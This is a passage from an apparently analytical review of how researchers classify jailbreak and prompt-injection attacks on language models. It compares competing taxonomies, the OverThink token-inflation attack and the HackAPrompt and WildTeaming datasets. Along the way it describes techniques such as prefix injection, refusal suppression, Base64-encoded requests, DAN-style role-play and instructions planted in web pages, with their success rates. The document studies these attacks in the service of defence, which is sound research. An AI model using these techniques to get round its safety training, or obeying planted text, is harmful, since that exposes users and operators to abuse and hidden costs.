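Rao and colleagues don't distinguish between jailbreaks and prompt injection. They trace "prompt injection" to blog posts from 2022 and report that "jailbreak" soon came to mean the same thing. They define a jailbreak as any malicious text meant to make a model depart from its developers' intentions. In one of their examples, a user gets an English-to-Spanish translator to produce Hindi, which counts as a jailbreak although no safety rule is involved. Wang and colleagues instead list the jailbreak as an attack and prompt injection as the technique for carrying it out.

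The three tests agree on typical cases but not on others.

| Case | Party attacked | Channel | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user obtains a forbidden answer through role-play | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| A web page makes an assistant forward its user's email | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| A user makes a translation service print a joke | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Injection |
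| A web page makes an assistant write hateful abuse to its user | Injection | Injection | Jailbreak |
| A user hides a forbidden request in a document and uploads it | Jailbreak | Injection | Jailbreak |

The rule broken is the most useful of the three for classifying harm, because it identifies what the attacker got the model to disregard. Defenders also need to know which channel the text came through, but they can record that separately. Iyer and colleagues do this in their grid of goals and techniques, where harmful output is a goal and indirect injection is a technique. The abusive web page would get both labels, and nobody would have to decide whether it counts as a jailbreak.

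But their grid has no entries for that combination. They explain that such an attack must get past both the model's separation of instructions from data and its safety training. Published examples usually add persuasion or obfuscation to the planted text, but the grid allows only one technique per class. The empty cell is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

### Higher costs with correct answers

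An attack can also do damage without changing the answer. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The attacker plants a harmless but laborious puzzle in a web page or other source that the application consults. The model works on the puzzle, then answers the user's question as it would have anyway. Whoever runs the application pays for the extra reasoning tokens, which users often can't see.

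The attacker's objective, slightly simplified, is

max over z\* of E[ R(q, z\*) ], subject to a\* ≈ a.

Here q is the user's question, z\* is the altered outside text, and R is the number of reasoning tokens. E is the average over repeated runs, since R varies from run to run. The answer with the attack, a\*, must be nearly the same as the answer without it, a, and must not mention the puzzle. The attacker has a reason to keep the answer correct, because a visible error might lead the user to complain.

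Kumar and colleagues report that the attack multiplied reasoning tokens by 13 on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, by 12 on MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories, and by 46 on SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages. These multiples partly depend on how much reasoning the questions needed without the attack. An extra 10,000 tokens would cost the operator the same whether a question normally took 200 tokens or 1,000, but the multiple would be 51 in the first case and 11 in the second. The attack therefore didn't necessarily cost the operator most on SQuAD.

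A smaller comparison covered several attacks on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, using at most 50 questions from FreshQA. In the last column, an answer gets full marks if it keeps to the user's question and half marks if it mixes in material from the attack.

| Attack | Reasoning tokens | Correct answers | Keeps to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 100% | 100% |
| ReasoningBomb | 1,100 | 80% | 50% |
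| Automated prompt optimisation | 590 | 60% | 100% |
| CatAttack | 1,610 | 80% | 50% |
| OverThink | 13,500 | 100% | 100% |

OverThink was the only attack that greatly increased the amount of reasoning, and the only one that left every answer correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CatAttack, the irrelevant-sentence attack from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, because CatAttack is mainly meant to cause wrong answers. Newer models are also vulnerable. GPT-5 normally used 560 reasoning tokens in these tests and up to 27.7 times as many under attack.

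Kumar and colleagues quote a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro. At that price, 920 tokens would cost about 25 cents and 13,500 about $3.65. A user with a flat subscription would pay nothing extra and might notice only a delay.

OverThink fits poorly into any scheme based on wrong or harmful output. A judge that reads only the answer would count the attack as a failure, because the answer is correct and harmless. Rao and colleagues' category of performance degradation doesn't cover it either, since they define that category by lower accuracy and OverThink doesn't lower accuracy. To count the attack as a success, the success set would have to include the hidden reasoning as well as the visible response.

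Availability is the closest of the traditional properties, and Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on energy use and delay under it in their index for older, predictive systems. But the service may keep working for as long as the operator can afford it. ThinkTrap, another attack that Iyer and colleagues describe, fits availability more clearly. It made responses take 100 times as long and cut a service's throughput to 1% of capacity with only five requests a minute, so other users would lose access.

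MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* category covers attacks meant to make a victim's AI service more expensive, including through prompts placed in a model's context. MITRE lists denial of service separately, in an entry that PromptRiskDB reproduces under impact. *Cost Harvesting* describes OverThink better than a category based on availability alone, although a large enough bill could eventually force an operator to restrict the service.

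The attack also doesn't fit the division by party attacked, because a third party harms the operator while the user gets the right answer. It is an injection when classified by channel. It is also an injection when classified by the rule broken, because the model follows planted instructions that neither the operator nor the user gave.

Attack success rate is hard to define here because the damage is a matter of degree. If three attacked questions use 2, 8 and 40 times the normal number of tokens, the success rate is 100% with a threshold of 2 times, 67% with a threshold of 5 and 33% with a threshold of 10. Reporting the increase itself avoids choosing an arbitrary threshold. Iyer and colleagues recommend measuring token use, delay, cost and throughput alongside the correctness of answers, so that testers can tell whether a model has become expensive or unreliable.

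## Classification by why the attack works

Some researchers classify jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit, since developers need to know the weakness to repair it. One prompt may make refusal an unlikely reply, while another puts the same request in a form that the model's safety training did not cover. The best-known scheme, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), attributes successful attacks to two causes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still uses this scheme to sort both attacks and detectors.

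### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and behave safely. Wei and colleagues call conflicts between these aims "competing objectives". The attacker writes a prompt that the model can answer only with forbidden content or with a response that its training to predict text and follow instructions has made very unlikely.

The conflict is part of the training procedure. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 builds on. In slightly simplified form, its developers maximised

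E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π₀) + γ · E[ log π(z) ].

Here x is a prompt, y is the response, and r is the reward model's score. The model in training is π, the model before this stage is π₀, and KL measures how far their predictions differ. The last term measures how well the model still predicts z, a sample of pretraining text. The first term can reward refusals, but the other two keep the model close to what it learned earlier. The weights β and γ set the balance among the three terms.

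Wei and colleagues built two kinds of attack on this idea. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin with a harmless-looking phrase. The model tends to comply because its training discouraged refusing harmless instructions, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow the phrase. GCG's suffix is meant to produce a similar opening without asking for it. In refusal suppression, the attacker forbids the wording that models normally use to refuse.

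They explain role-play prompts such as DAN in the same way. These prompts give the model detailed instructions for playing a character and specify how its reply must begin.

### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model can acquire abilities that its safety training never covered. "Mismatched generalisation" means that the model's abilities carry over to an unusual kind of prompt but its tendency to refuse does not.

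The main example is a request encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Wei and colleagues suggest that large models learn Base64 during pretraining, but that their training probably includes no examples of refusing a Base64 request. Other examples include ciphers, translation, synonyms for sensitive words and a long run of unrelated requests.

The two causes overlap in these lists. Wei and colleagues class unusual output formats, such as the data format JSON, as mismatched generalisation. They class style injection, in which the attacker demands a style that refusals rarely have, as competing objectives, but one of the style injections they tested is a request for JSON.

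### The evidence in *Jailbroken*

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of on-topic answers for some of the attacks.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
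| None | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| The same with a neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| The same with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | 56% | 66% |
| The most complex combination | 94% | 81% |

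With 32 requests, each one counts for about 3 percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The most complex combination did about as well on a further 317 requests, with success rates of 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude.

The neutral greeting and the reversed rules are controls, and they show that the content of the instruction matters. They can't show which part of training is responsible. A refusal may be unlikely after the injected phrase because of pretraining, as Wei and colleagues think, or because the safety data contained few refusals that start that way, which would be mismatched generalisation.

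GPT-3.5 Turbo provides better evidence for mismatched generalisation. When request and reply were both in Base64, it gave on-topic answers 3% of the time and unclear responses 91%. The model was not well defended, since AIM, a popular role-play prompt, worked for 97% of requests, compared with 75% for GPT-4. The Base64 weakness therefore seems to appear only once a model can read Base64, as the hypothesis predicts.

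The other Base64 results fit mismatched generalisation less well. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 refused 88% of the time, so its safety training evidently carried over to most encoded requests. The success rate rose substantially only when the reply had to be in Base64 too. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening of the reply influences whether the model refuses, and note that prefix injection exploits the same property. Their main example of mismatched generalisation may therefore work in large part because of competing objectives.

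Wei and colleagues also argue that the two causes are confirmed by their usefulness in designing new attacks. This gives the theory some support, but AIM, which its author devised without the theory, did better on GPT-4 than every new attack except the most complex combination. On Claude, AIM failed completely and the combinations worked. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they have only "indirect confirmation", because the models were proprietary.

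### A third cause and a mixed class

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, keep both causes and add a third, lack of robustness. They define all three by regions of the training data. The pretraining region contains all the text from the first phase. The helpful and harmful regions contain the responses that the safety data marks as helpful or harmful, and a response can be both. In symbols:

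competing objectives = helpful ∩ harmful

mismatched generalisation = pretraining − (helpful ∪ harmful)

lack of robustness = the thinly covered parts of harmful.

The third region differs from the second only in having a few examples instead of none. The paper gives no threshold for "thinly covered", and nobody outside the developer could apply one without seeing the safety data.

Peláez-González and colleagues use a more familiar definition of robustness, in which a small change to the input that would not affect a person's response should not affect the model's. They place 18 text attacks, including GCG, in the robustness class. But GCG's nonsense suffixes are also unlikely to appear in safety training data, so the attack would fit mismatched generalisation equally well.

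Some similar attacks end up in different classes. PAIR and TAP both use one language model to write and refine prompts for another, but Peláez-González and colleagues class PAIR under competing objectives and TAP under robustness. When the attacker writes an affirmative opening directly into the model's reply, they class the attack under mismatched generalisation, whereas Wei and colleagues class an attack that only asks the model for such an opening under competing objectives. Both groups give the same explanation for what happens next, which is that the opening makes a refusal an unlikely continuation.

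A fourth class holds mixed attacks. Peláez-González and colleagues list ten text methods in it and record which causes each one combines. The ten include the attacks from *Jailbroken*, classified as a mixture of that paper's two causes. The 2026 journal version has the same four classes.

### Weaknesses in training and in generation

Zhou, Sun and Meng (2026) complain in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* that most surveys describe how jailbreaks are carried out but explain little about why they work. Their scheme covers the two separately. The operational part records the pattern of queries, whether the prompt reads naturally, the access required and any use of other language models. The technical part groups attacks by the weakness they exploit, in four main classes. The table includes the defences they suggest for each class.

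| Weakness | Where it arises | Explanation | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution input | Training | Safety data is sparse for this language or format | Wider safety data, detection of unusual input |
| Implicit pattern | Training | The model has learned common human reactions, for example to persuasion | Training on role-play and appeals to authority |
| Attention dilution | Generation | Other text draws attention away from the harmful part | Splitting the input, monitoring attention |
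| Prefix dependency | Generation | The model continues from an opening without reconsidering it | Checks during and after generation |

Out-of-distribution input is close to mismatched generalisation, and prefix dependency is half of Wei and colleagues' explanation for prefix injection. Attention dilution is the most distinct addition. Attention is the weight a model gives to each token as it processes the others. Zhou and colleagues define the degree of dilution as

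D = (length of altered prompt / length of request) × (attention on distracting tokens / attention on harmful tokens).

If an attacker puts a 20-token request into a 400-token prompt, and distracting tokens receive 90% of the attention and harmful ones 10%, then D = 20 × 9 = 180. A model computes many sets of attention weights in each layer, and the formula does not specify which to use. Zhou and colleagues report no measurements of D, so they assign this label by examining how an attack is built.

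The classification covers 43 methods and allows several labels for each. Grouped by the main weakness they exploit, 20 are implicit-pattern attacks, nine are out-of-distribution attacks, nine exploit prefix dependency and five dilute attention. Some labels are hard to reconcile with the definitions. For example, GCG is labelled as exploiting both an implicit pattern and prefix dependency, but an implicit pattern is supposed to resemble human behaviour, and GCG's string of unrelated tokens doesn't obviously do so.

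### Seven types with different bases

Xu and colleagues say each of their seven types has a distinct mechanism, but the types mix different bases of classification, as do the examples in the opening section. The table lists the basis of each type and, in the last column, the number of methods in their survey.

| Type | Defining feature | Kind of feature | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobe | Gradients, output probabilities or similar signals guide the search | Search procedure | 9 |
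| Strategy | A person devises a persuasive or misleading frame | Rhetorical device | 8 |
| LLM | Another language model writes or refines the prompt | Search procedure | 6 |
| Multi-round | The attack builds up over several turns | Delivery | 5 |
| Flaw | The prompt exploits a weakness such as a gap in training data | Model weakness | 3 |
| Shuffle | The attacker reorders or lightly edits the text | Editing | 2 |
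| Template | The attacker mutates complete, ready-made prompts | Search procedure | 1 |

Only the flaw type is defined by a weakness in the model. The other types describe what the attacker does, which may be easier to observe but doesn't explain why the model complies. An attacker using a logprob search might find a prompt that exploits any of the weaknesses in the other schemes.

The types also separate attacks that disguise a request. CipherChat, which uses ciphers, is in the flaw type. FlipAttack, which reorders characters or words, is in the shuffle type, and CodeAttacker, which presents the request as computer code, is in the strategy type. All three could work for the same reason: the model can recover the request but has not learned to refuse it in that form.

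### Classes defined by a missing defence

Iyer and colleagues avoid explaining the model's behaviour. They define each of their six techniques by an ideal defence that would stop it.

| Technique | Defence that would stop it |
|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always gives instructions their proper priority |
| Persuasion | Safety training that withstands social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | A model that decodes every form of text perfectly |
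| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well for text, images and other inputs |
| Indirect injection | A model that perfectly separates the operator, the user and outside data |
| Model internals | Protections built into the architecture |

The definition of obfuscation looks wrong. GPT-4 could decode Base64 and still answered a third of the requests when the reply was encoded too, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected because it couldn't decode them. Perfect decoding helps only if the model or a filter then recognises the request as harmful and stops it. The other description of obfuscation, as bypassing input filters, is more plausible because a filter that could decode the request might block it.

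The definition is also hard to apply when several defences would stop the same attack. Safety training that worked in every language, code and situation would stop both persuasion and obfuscation. An attack that puts a role-play into cipher might survive a defence against only one of the two techniques. The definition works best when each ideal defence is narrow and each attack exploits only one weakness.

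Iyer and colleagues applied the test individually to only 174 of their 507 classes of attack. They assigned techniques to the other 333 based on their position in an existing hierarchy. The second model that reclassified 200 attacks usually agreed on the goal, but it agreed on both the goal and the technique for only 80.5% of them.

### Role-play and encoded requests

Every scheme puts the role-play request and the encoded request in different classes, though one gives them a label in common.

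| Scheme | What the class identifies | Role-play request | Encoded request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Flaw in training | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Region of training data | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Weakness in training or generation | Implicit pattern, attention dilution | Out-of-distribution input, attention dilution |
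| Xu and colleagues | Usually what the attacker does | Strategy | Flaw |
| Iyer and colleagues | Missing defence | Persuasion | Obfuscation |

This agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right, because even a scheme based only on appearance would separate a fictional scene from a cipher. A causal class should also predict what would make the attack stop working.

If role-play attacks exploit competing objectives, developers should be able to suppress them only by making the model less willing to follow role-play instructions, which should also make harmless role-play worse. If the attacks exploit a gap in the safety data, training on varied examples should teach the model to refuse harmful role-play, even with characters that were not in the examples, while still playing harmless characters. The second result would be good evidence that Wei and colleagues misclassified role-play.

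Claude v1.3 is a partial test of whether targeted training data can close the gap. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and three of the four popular role-play prompts they tried failed on every harmful request. The fourth worked on 9%, although the paper's text gives 0% for all four. Claude's resistance suggests that targeted data can close the gap, but it also refused a harmless control request inside the same role-plays, as competing objectives would predict. Claude and GPT-4 differ in too many other ways for comparing them to settle the question.

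For the encoded request, mismatched generalisation implies that adding encoded examples to the safety data would restore refusals. If the model then refused encoded requests when replying in plain English but still answered them when told to encode its reply, competing objectives would be the better class, because the demand for an encoded reply would look more like style injection. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 refused most encoded requests when it could reply normally, which gives some support to this classification. The finding isn't decisive, because the safety data may also have lacked encoded refusals, which would be a gap on the output side.

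Attention dilution needs a different test. A researcher could surround the same role-play or cipher with increasing amounts of harmless text, using a model whose safety training included prompts of every length tested. If attention to the harmful part fell as expected but the attack didn't succeed more often, dilution would be a doubtful explanation for that attack.

Iyer and colleagues' definitions are easier to test, at least approximately, because a tester can add a defence without retraining the model. Suppose a filter correctly decodes an encoded request, recognises it as harmful, and passes only the decoded text to the model. If the attack still succeeds, obfuscation can't be the whole explanation. Most of Xu and colleagues' types don't require such an experiment, because a reader can tell from how the prompt was made whether it is a persuasive frame or a light edit. The only dispute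 is over which feature is dominant.

### Whether the classes identify causes

The main objection to classifying attacks by cause is that researchers infer the causes from prompts and responses without measuring them in the model. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model's pull towards complying with a prompt is h, its pull towards refusing is s, and

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − h)).

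With h = 2 and s = 4, the model complies 12% of the time. An attack through competing objectives might raise h to 5, and an attack through mismatched generalisation might lower s to 1. Either attack would raise the compliance rate to 73%. The rate depends only on the difference between h and s, so it doesn't show which one the attack changed.

The same problem affects evidence from combined attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents attacks that combine several techniques as support for mismatched generalisation, on the hypothesis that the combination takes the model beyond its safety training. But if a model started with h = 2 and s = 6, and two techniques each raised h by 3, the model would comply 27% of the time with one technique and 88% with both. A combination can therefore work much better than either technique alone without any gap in the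 safety data.

The difficulty remains in the later surveys. Peláez-González and colleagues write that the reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to divide an attack's success among several mechanisms, and that some quantities in their formulas can't yet be measured. Researchers can also look for differences in a model's internal states, which Zhang and colleagues track from layer to layer to detect jailbreaks.

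A more direct experiment would train three copies of one pretrained model. One copy would get wider safety data, another would put more weight on safety without changing the data, and the third would have neither change. If only the wider data stopped an attack, mismatched generalisation would be the better explanation; if only the greater weight did, competing objectives would be. Wei and colleagues called for open replications of safety-trained models to allow this kind of detailed study, but neither their paper nor the two later surveys include such an experiment.

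These classes can still guide training. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks on models that handle text and images, reports that the two causes have inspired defences. To address mismatched generalisation, developers could broaden the safety data and use filters that can read whatever the model can read. To address competing objectives, they could change what they optimise, for example by including human values from pretraining onwards. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will solve neither problem, and that more data will not by itself remove a conflict between objectives.

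This reply justifies using the causes as hypotheses about what to try, but not treating them as established, because a wrong label can lead a developer to the wrong repair. A developer who believed that role-play attacks work purely because of conflicting objectives might neglect the safety data, although targeted data seems to have worked against most of the role-play prompts tried on Claude v1.3. That repair was narrow, since for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks still got an answer from Claude.

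## How taxonomies are built and checked for agreement

A taxonomy of attacks depends on both the property its builders sort by and where they found their examples. Builders have interviewed attackers, run contests and exercises, searched chat logs, drawn on commercial testing and collected published papers. Each source over-represents some attacks, and a class can be missing just because nobody in the sample had a reason to use it. Two people using the same definitions may also assign the same attack to different classes.

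### Interviews

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people about how and why they attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, when the activity had no settled name. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others.

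The researchers analysed the interviews using grounded theory, which means they derived categories from what people told them instead of starting with a hypothesis. They attached 265 different tags to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the tags into 16 categories, and revised these until they had a taxonomy of 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

Interviews can reveal what an attacker was trying to do, which is often unclear from a prompt. But Inie and colleagues drew their sample from a small community that shared its jailbreaks openly. The interviewees described their aims as non-malicious, and the study covered only attacks written by hand, so it provides little evidence about criminals or automated searches. The researchers stopped at 28 interviews because new ones were adding little to their categories. This suggests they had covered the community's methods, but people who swap techniques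 and recommend each other for interviews are likely to know the same ones.

Two researchers tagged three interviews together and then recruited one of the interviewees as a third coder. The three split the next ten interviews between them, tagged two more jointly, and left the last 13 to the first author, so 23 of the 28 interviews had only one coder each. Their account of the method gives no figure for agreement between coders. They argue that an unusual answer matters as much as a typical one in this kind of study, because a technique that only one person uses is still a technique. That is a good reason not to count how many people use each technique, but it doesn't show that another researcher would identify the same 35 techniques.

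### Contests and set tasks

Researchers can collect far more examples by setting attackers a goal. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports a public contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against GPT-3, ChatGPT and FlanT5-XXL. In each of ten challenges, the model was given an ordinary task such as translation, and the entrant had to make it output a fixed phrase or a hidden key instead. A program could check for success by comparing text, so the contest needed neither harmful content nor a judge model.

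The researchers built their taxonomy by listing the techniques in earlier papers, merging duplicates, adding new techniques from the contest and choosing one definition for each. They also recorded which techniques contain others. They call the resulting taxonomy of 29 techniques data-driven, but much of it comes from the earlier papers.

The rules of the contest influenced what people wrote. For a challenge of difficulty d and a prompt of n tokens, the score was

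score = d × (100,000 − n), doubled if the target was ChatGPT.

ChatGPT tended to keep writing after the required phrase, which made the attempt fail. One team prevented this by padding the input until the model had room for only a very short reply. Under the scoring formula, 4,000 extra tokens would lower the score by 4%, while attacking ChatGPT doubled it. (The 4% is based on the formula's figure of 100,000, but the paper's worked example uses 10,000.) This technique, called context overflow, is now a class in the taxonomy, but it wouldn't help an attacker who wanted a long harmful answer.

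Inie and colleagues also question whether the contest's fixed goal influenced entrants' strategies, and it probably did. Every challenge required entrants to divert the model from a harmless task, so they had an obvious reason to tell it to ignore its instructions and little reason to disguise a dangerous subject. A technique's frequency in the contest is therefore a poor guide to its frequency among jailbreaks.

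A taxonomy also depends on which of the contest's prompts it includes. Entrants tried 560,161 prompts in a practice area, where 7.7% succeeded, and submitted 41,596 for scoring, of which 83.2% succeeded. A taxonomy built only from the scored prompts would miss many of the ideas that failed.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller exercise with more varied goals. In this red-teaming exercise (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their nine tasks included eliciting biased statements, obtaining dangerous information and extracting a hidden word. The exercise produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial prompts each.

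Their taxonomy has three levels. For example, the impersonation family contains role-play, which contains the use of a defined persona. They drew the classes from earlier papers and refined them using the conversations. The table lists the seven families, the number of conversations in which students used each, and the share of those conversations that succeeded.

| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
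|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or an imaginary setting | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Adds instructions that compete with safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Splits up the request or buries it among other tasks | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, pleads or threatens | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Builds up a misleading context | 198 | 17.2% |
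| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes how the request is written | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority or an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11.0% |

"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data, but here it refers to the conversation.

The success rates do not compare the families fairly, because students chose their own techniques, often combined several, and faced tasks of very different difficulty. Attacks on the task of getting around an arbitrary restriction succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 14% for all conversations.

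Giarrusso and colleagues put another 51 attacks in a separate category called "automatic attacks", because these attacks relied mainly on triggers that other researchers had found by optimisation. Yet their definition of "lexical techniques", which belong to the obfuscation family, includes such triggers. The separate category groups attacks by how their triggers were found, although the list is supposed to describe mechanisms. If no conversation is in both categories, adding the automatic attacks to obfuscation would raise that family's success rate from 9.4% to about 13%, which would no longer be the lowest.

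The two-hour limit favoured quick, familiar tricks, and results from one small model may not apply to other models. The researchers describe their taxonomy as empirically validated, but they refined and applied the classes using the same conversations. A new set of conversations would have been a better test.

### Chat logs

Attackers in a contest know that someone will study their prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) instead uses LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of conversations with chatbots, whose users had no instructions to attack anything. The researchers went from conversations to classes in five steps:

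1. They took single-turn conversations in which a moderation program had flagged the prompt or the reply as harmful.
2. They sent the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept those that drew a harmful response, according to a classifier. This left 16,854 prompts.
3. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics.
4. They gave GPT-4 this list and asked it to find every tactic in each prompt, adding new ones where necessary. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances.
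5. A program converted the definitions of the tactics into vectors and grouped similar ones into 5,688 clusters.

The filter in the second step was meant to remove plain requests, which the model should refuse. But a lightly trained model may also answer some plain requests, so part of the sample may not be jailbreaks. Two of the 35 initial tactics are asking politely and asking for something rare, neither of which disguises the request. The filter could also remove real attacks, such as a prompt in a cipher that a larger model could read but a model with 7 billion parameters may fail to decode. Attacks that build up over several turns were missing even before filtering.

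The researchers grouped definitions using a threshold of 0.75, and a different threshold would have given a different number of clusters. They also told GPT-4 to be exhaustive, which may have raised its average of 6.3 tactics per prompt. The average was between 3.9 and 4.7 for prompts from three automated methods, and 6.6 for a collection of DAN prompts.

The interview study and the chat logs suggest very different numbers of techniques still to be found. Clustered separately, LMSYS-Chat-1M gave 2,526 clusters and WildChat gave 3,903, a total of 6,429. Pooling them reduced the total only to 5,688, so most clusters were specific to one collection, and a third collection would probably add many more. Part of the difference arises because the clusters are more detailed, and a single technique in the interview study could cover dozens of them. But the difference also suggests that 28 people from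 one community had not described everything that users try.

### A security vendor's list

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, maintains a taxonomy of adversarial prompt engineering (APE). Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) say in *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* that they based it on real uses, red-teaming, new research and attacks they had observed. They group prompts into techniques and techniques into tactics. For example, faking a tool call and faking earlier conversation are techniques within the tactic of context manipulation.

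HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* separates the attacker's objectives from techniques because an analyst can see a technique in the prompt but usually has to infer the objective from context. The analyst can label the visible behaviour first and add an objective when there is enough evidence.

A vendor can see attacks on working products that never appear in a research paper, but outsiders can't tell how well its examples represent attacks in general. Parker and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used or how they chose them. The list may over-represent the systems that HiddenLayer's customers run and the attacks that its testers prefer. HiddenLayer also uses the taxonomy in its red-team work, so it has a commercial reason to promote it. Parker and colleagues don't claim that the taxonomy is final or authoritative, and they accept that its categories may overlap.

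### Classifying 932 papers

Iyer and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, built the largest of these taxonomies from published research, using a language model for most of the reading. They took the papers from Promptfoo's database of attacks on language models. Promptfoo also sells tools for testing such models. The table shows which steps people carried out and which they left to software.

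| Step | Who or what did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Select papers | The researchers, from Promptfoo's database | 932 papers |
| Find the attacks in each paper | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6,366 mentions in 863 papers |
| Merge different names for one attack | A program, using rules and over 50 lists of variants that the researchers wrote | 2,521 groups |
| Design the classes | The researchers | 507 classes |
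| Assign groups to classes | Gemini 3.1 Pro for 95.2%, name matching for the rest | 2,360 groups assigned |
| Review what was left | The researchers | 161 groups dropped |

The other 69 papers contained no relevant attacks, which had to work while a model was in use, not during its training.

Only 401 of the 507 classes contain an attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106 from security literature or by reasoning about possible threats. These include hiding instructions in audio and placing them in calendar invitations. Testers can use the empty classes as reminders to try attacks that the papers leave out. The grid of goals and techniques also includes these classes. But they make up 21% of the total, so the number of classes partly reflects how many possibilities the researchers thought of.

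The collection is large but not a random sample of the field. Iyer and colleagues found that it contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in another survey. Papers in the collection mentioned the techniques from all 18 missing papers, so the omissions affected the counts more than the classes. The collection also includes only English papers and is weighted towards recent work, with three papers from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026.

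To check Gemini's extraction, an expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to understand. Gemini had found 76 of these (89.4%), with no false positives. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, though some papers described them at the same length as famous attacks in the same paragraph. Gemini also put five of the 76 in the wrong class, so it found and correctly classified 71 of the 85 (84%). This estimate is rough because the expert had seen Gemini's output for eight of the papers before checking them.

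### Cohen's kappa

To find out whether people can apply a taxonomy consistently, researchers have two annotators classify the same attacks separately and count how often they agree. Some of this agreement would occur even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement is the sum, over all classes, of the share of attacks one annotator put in the class times the share the other annotator put in it.

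Suppose two annotators sort attacks into two classes and agree on 86% of them. If each annotator puts half the attacks in each class, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and

κ = (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72.

If each puts 80% in one class and 20% in the other, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and

κ = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56.

The same 86% is less impressive in the second case because two annotators who both favour the common class will often agree by accident.

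Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare classes. In the exercise by Giarrusso and colleagues, students used privilege escalation in 100 of 1,364 conversations, or 7.3%. Two annotators who each applied that label at random to 7.3% of the conversations would agree 86% of the time, but their kappa would be about 0 because nearly all of that agreement would come from conversations that neither had labeled.

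### The checks by Iyer and colleagues

Iyer and colleagues had two experts examine 200 of Gemini's classifications, with extra examples from the rarer categories. They report that 184 (92.0%) were correct. Of the 16 errors, 12 were in the right broad category but the wrong class. Accuracy was lowest for attacks that disclose information, at 73%, although this figure comes from only 15 examples.

The experts also labelled 115 attacks separately, which let the researchers calculate kappa. Each of the table's 24 cells is one combination of a goal and a technique.

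| Level | Number of categories | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 507 | 70.4% | 0.70 |
| Cell | 24 | 86.1% | 0.84 |

With 507 classes, experts so rarely agree by chance that kappa is almost the same as the plain percentage of agreement. Agreement is higher for cells because two experts can choose different classes in the same cell, as they did in 18 of their 34 disagreements. Ignoring these differences is acceptable for someone who only needs the cell, but the taxonomy of 507 classes is less reliable than the figure of 86.1% suggests.

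Even the class-level figure may be too high. The experts did not see each other's answers, but both were judging the class that Gemini had proposed. This probably brought their answers closer together than if they had each chosen a class themselves, and kappa can't correct for that.

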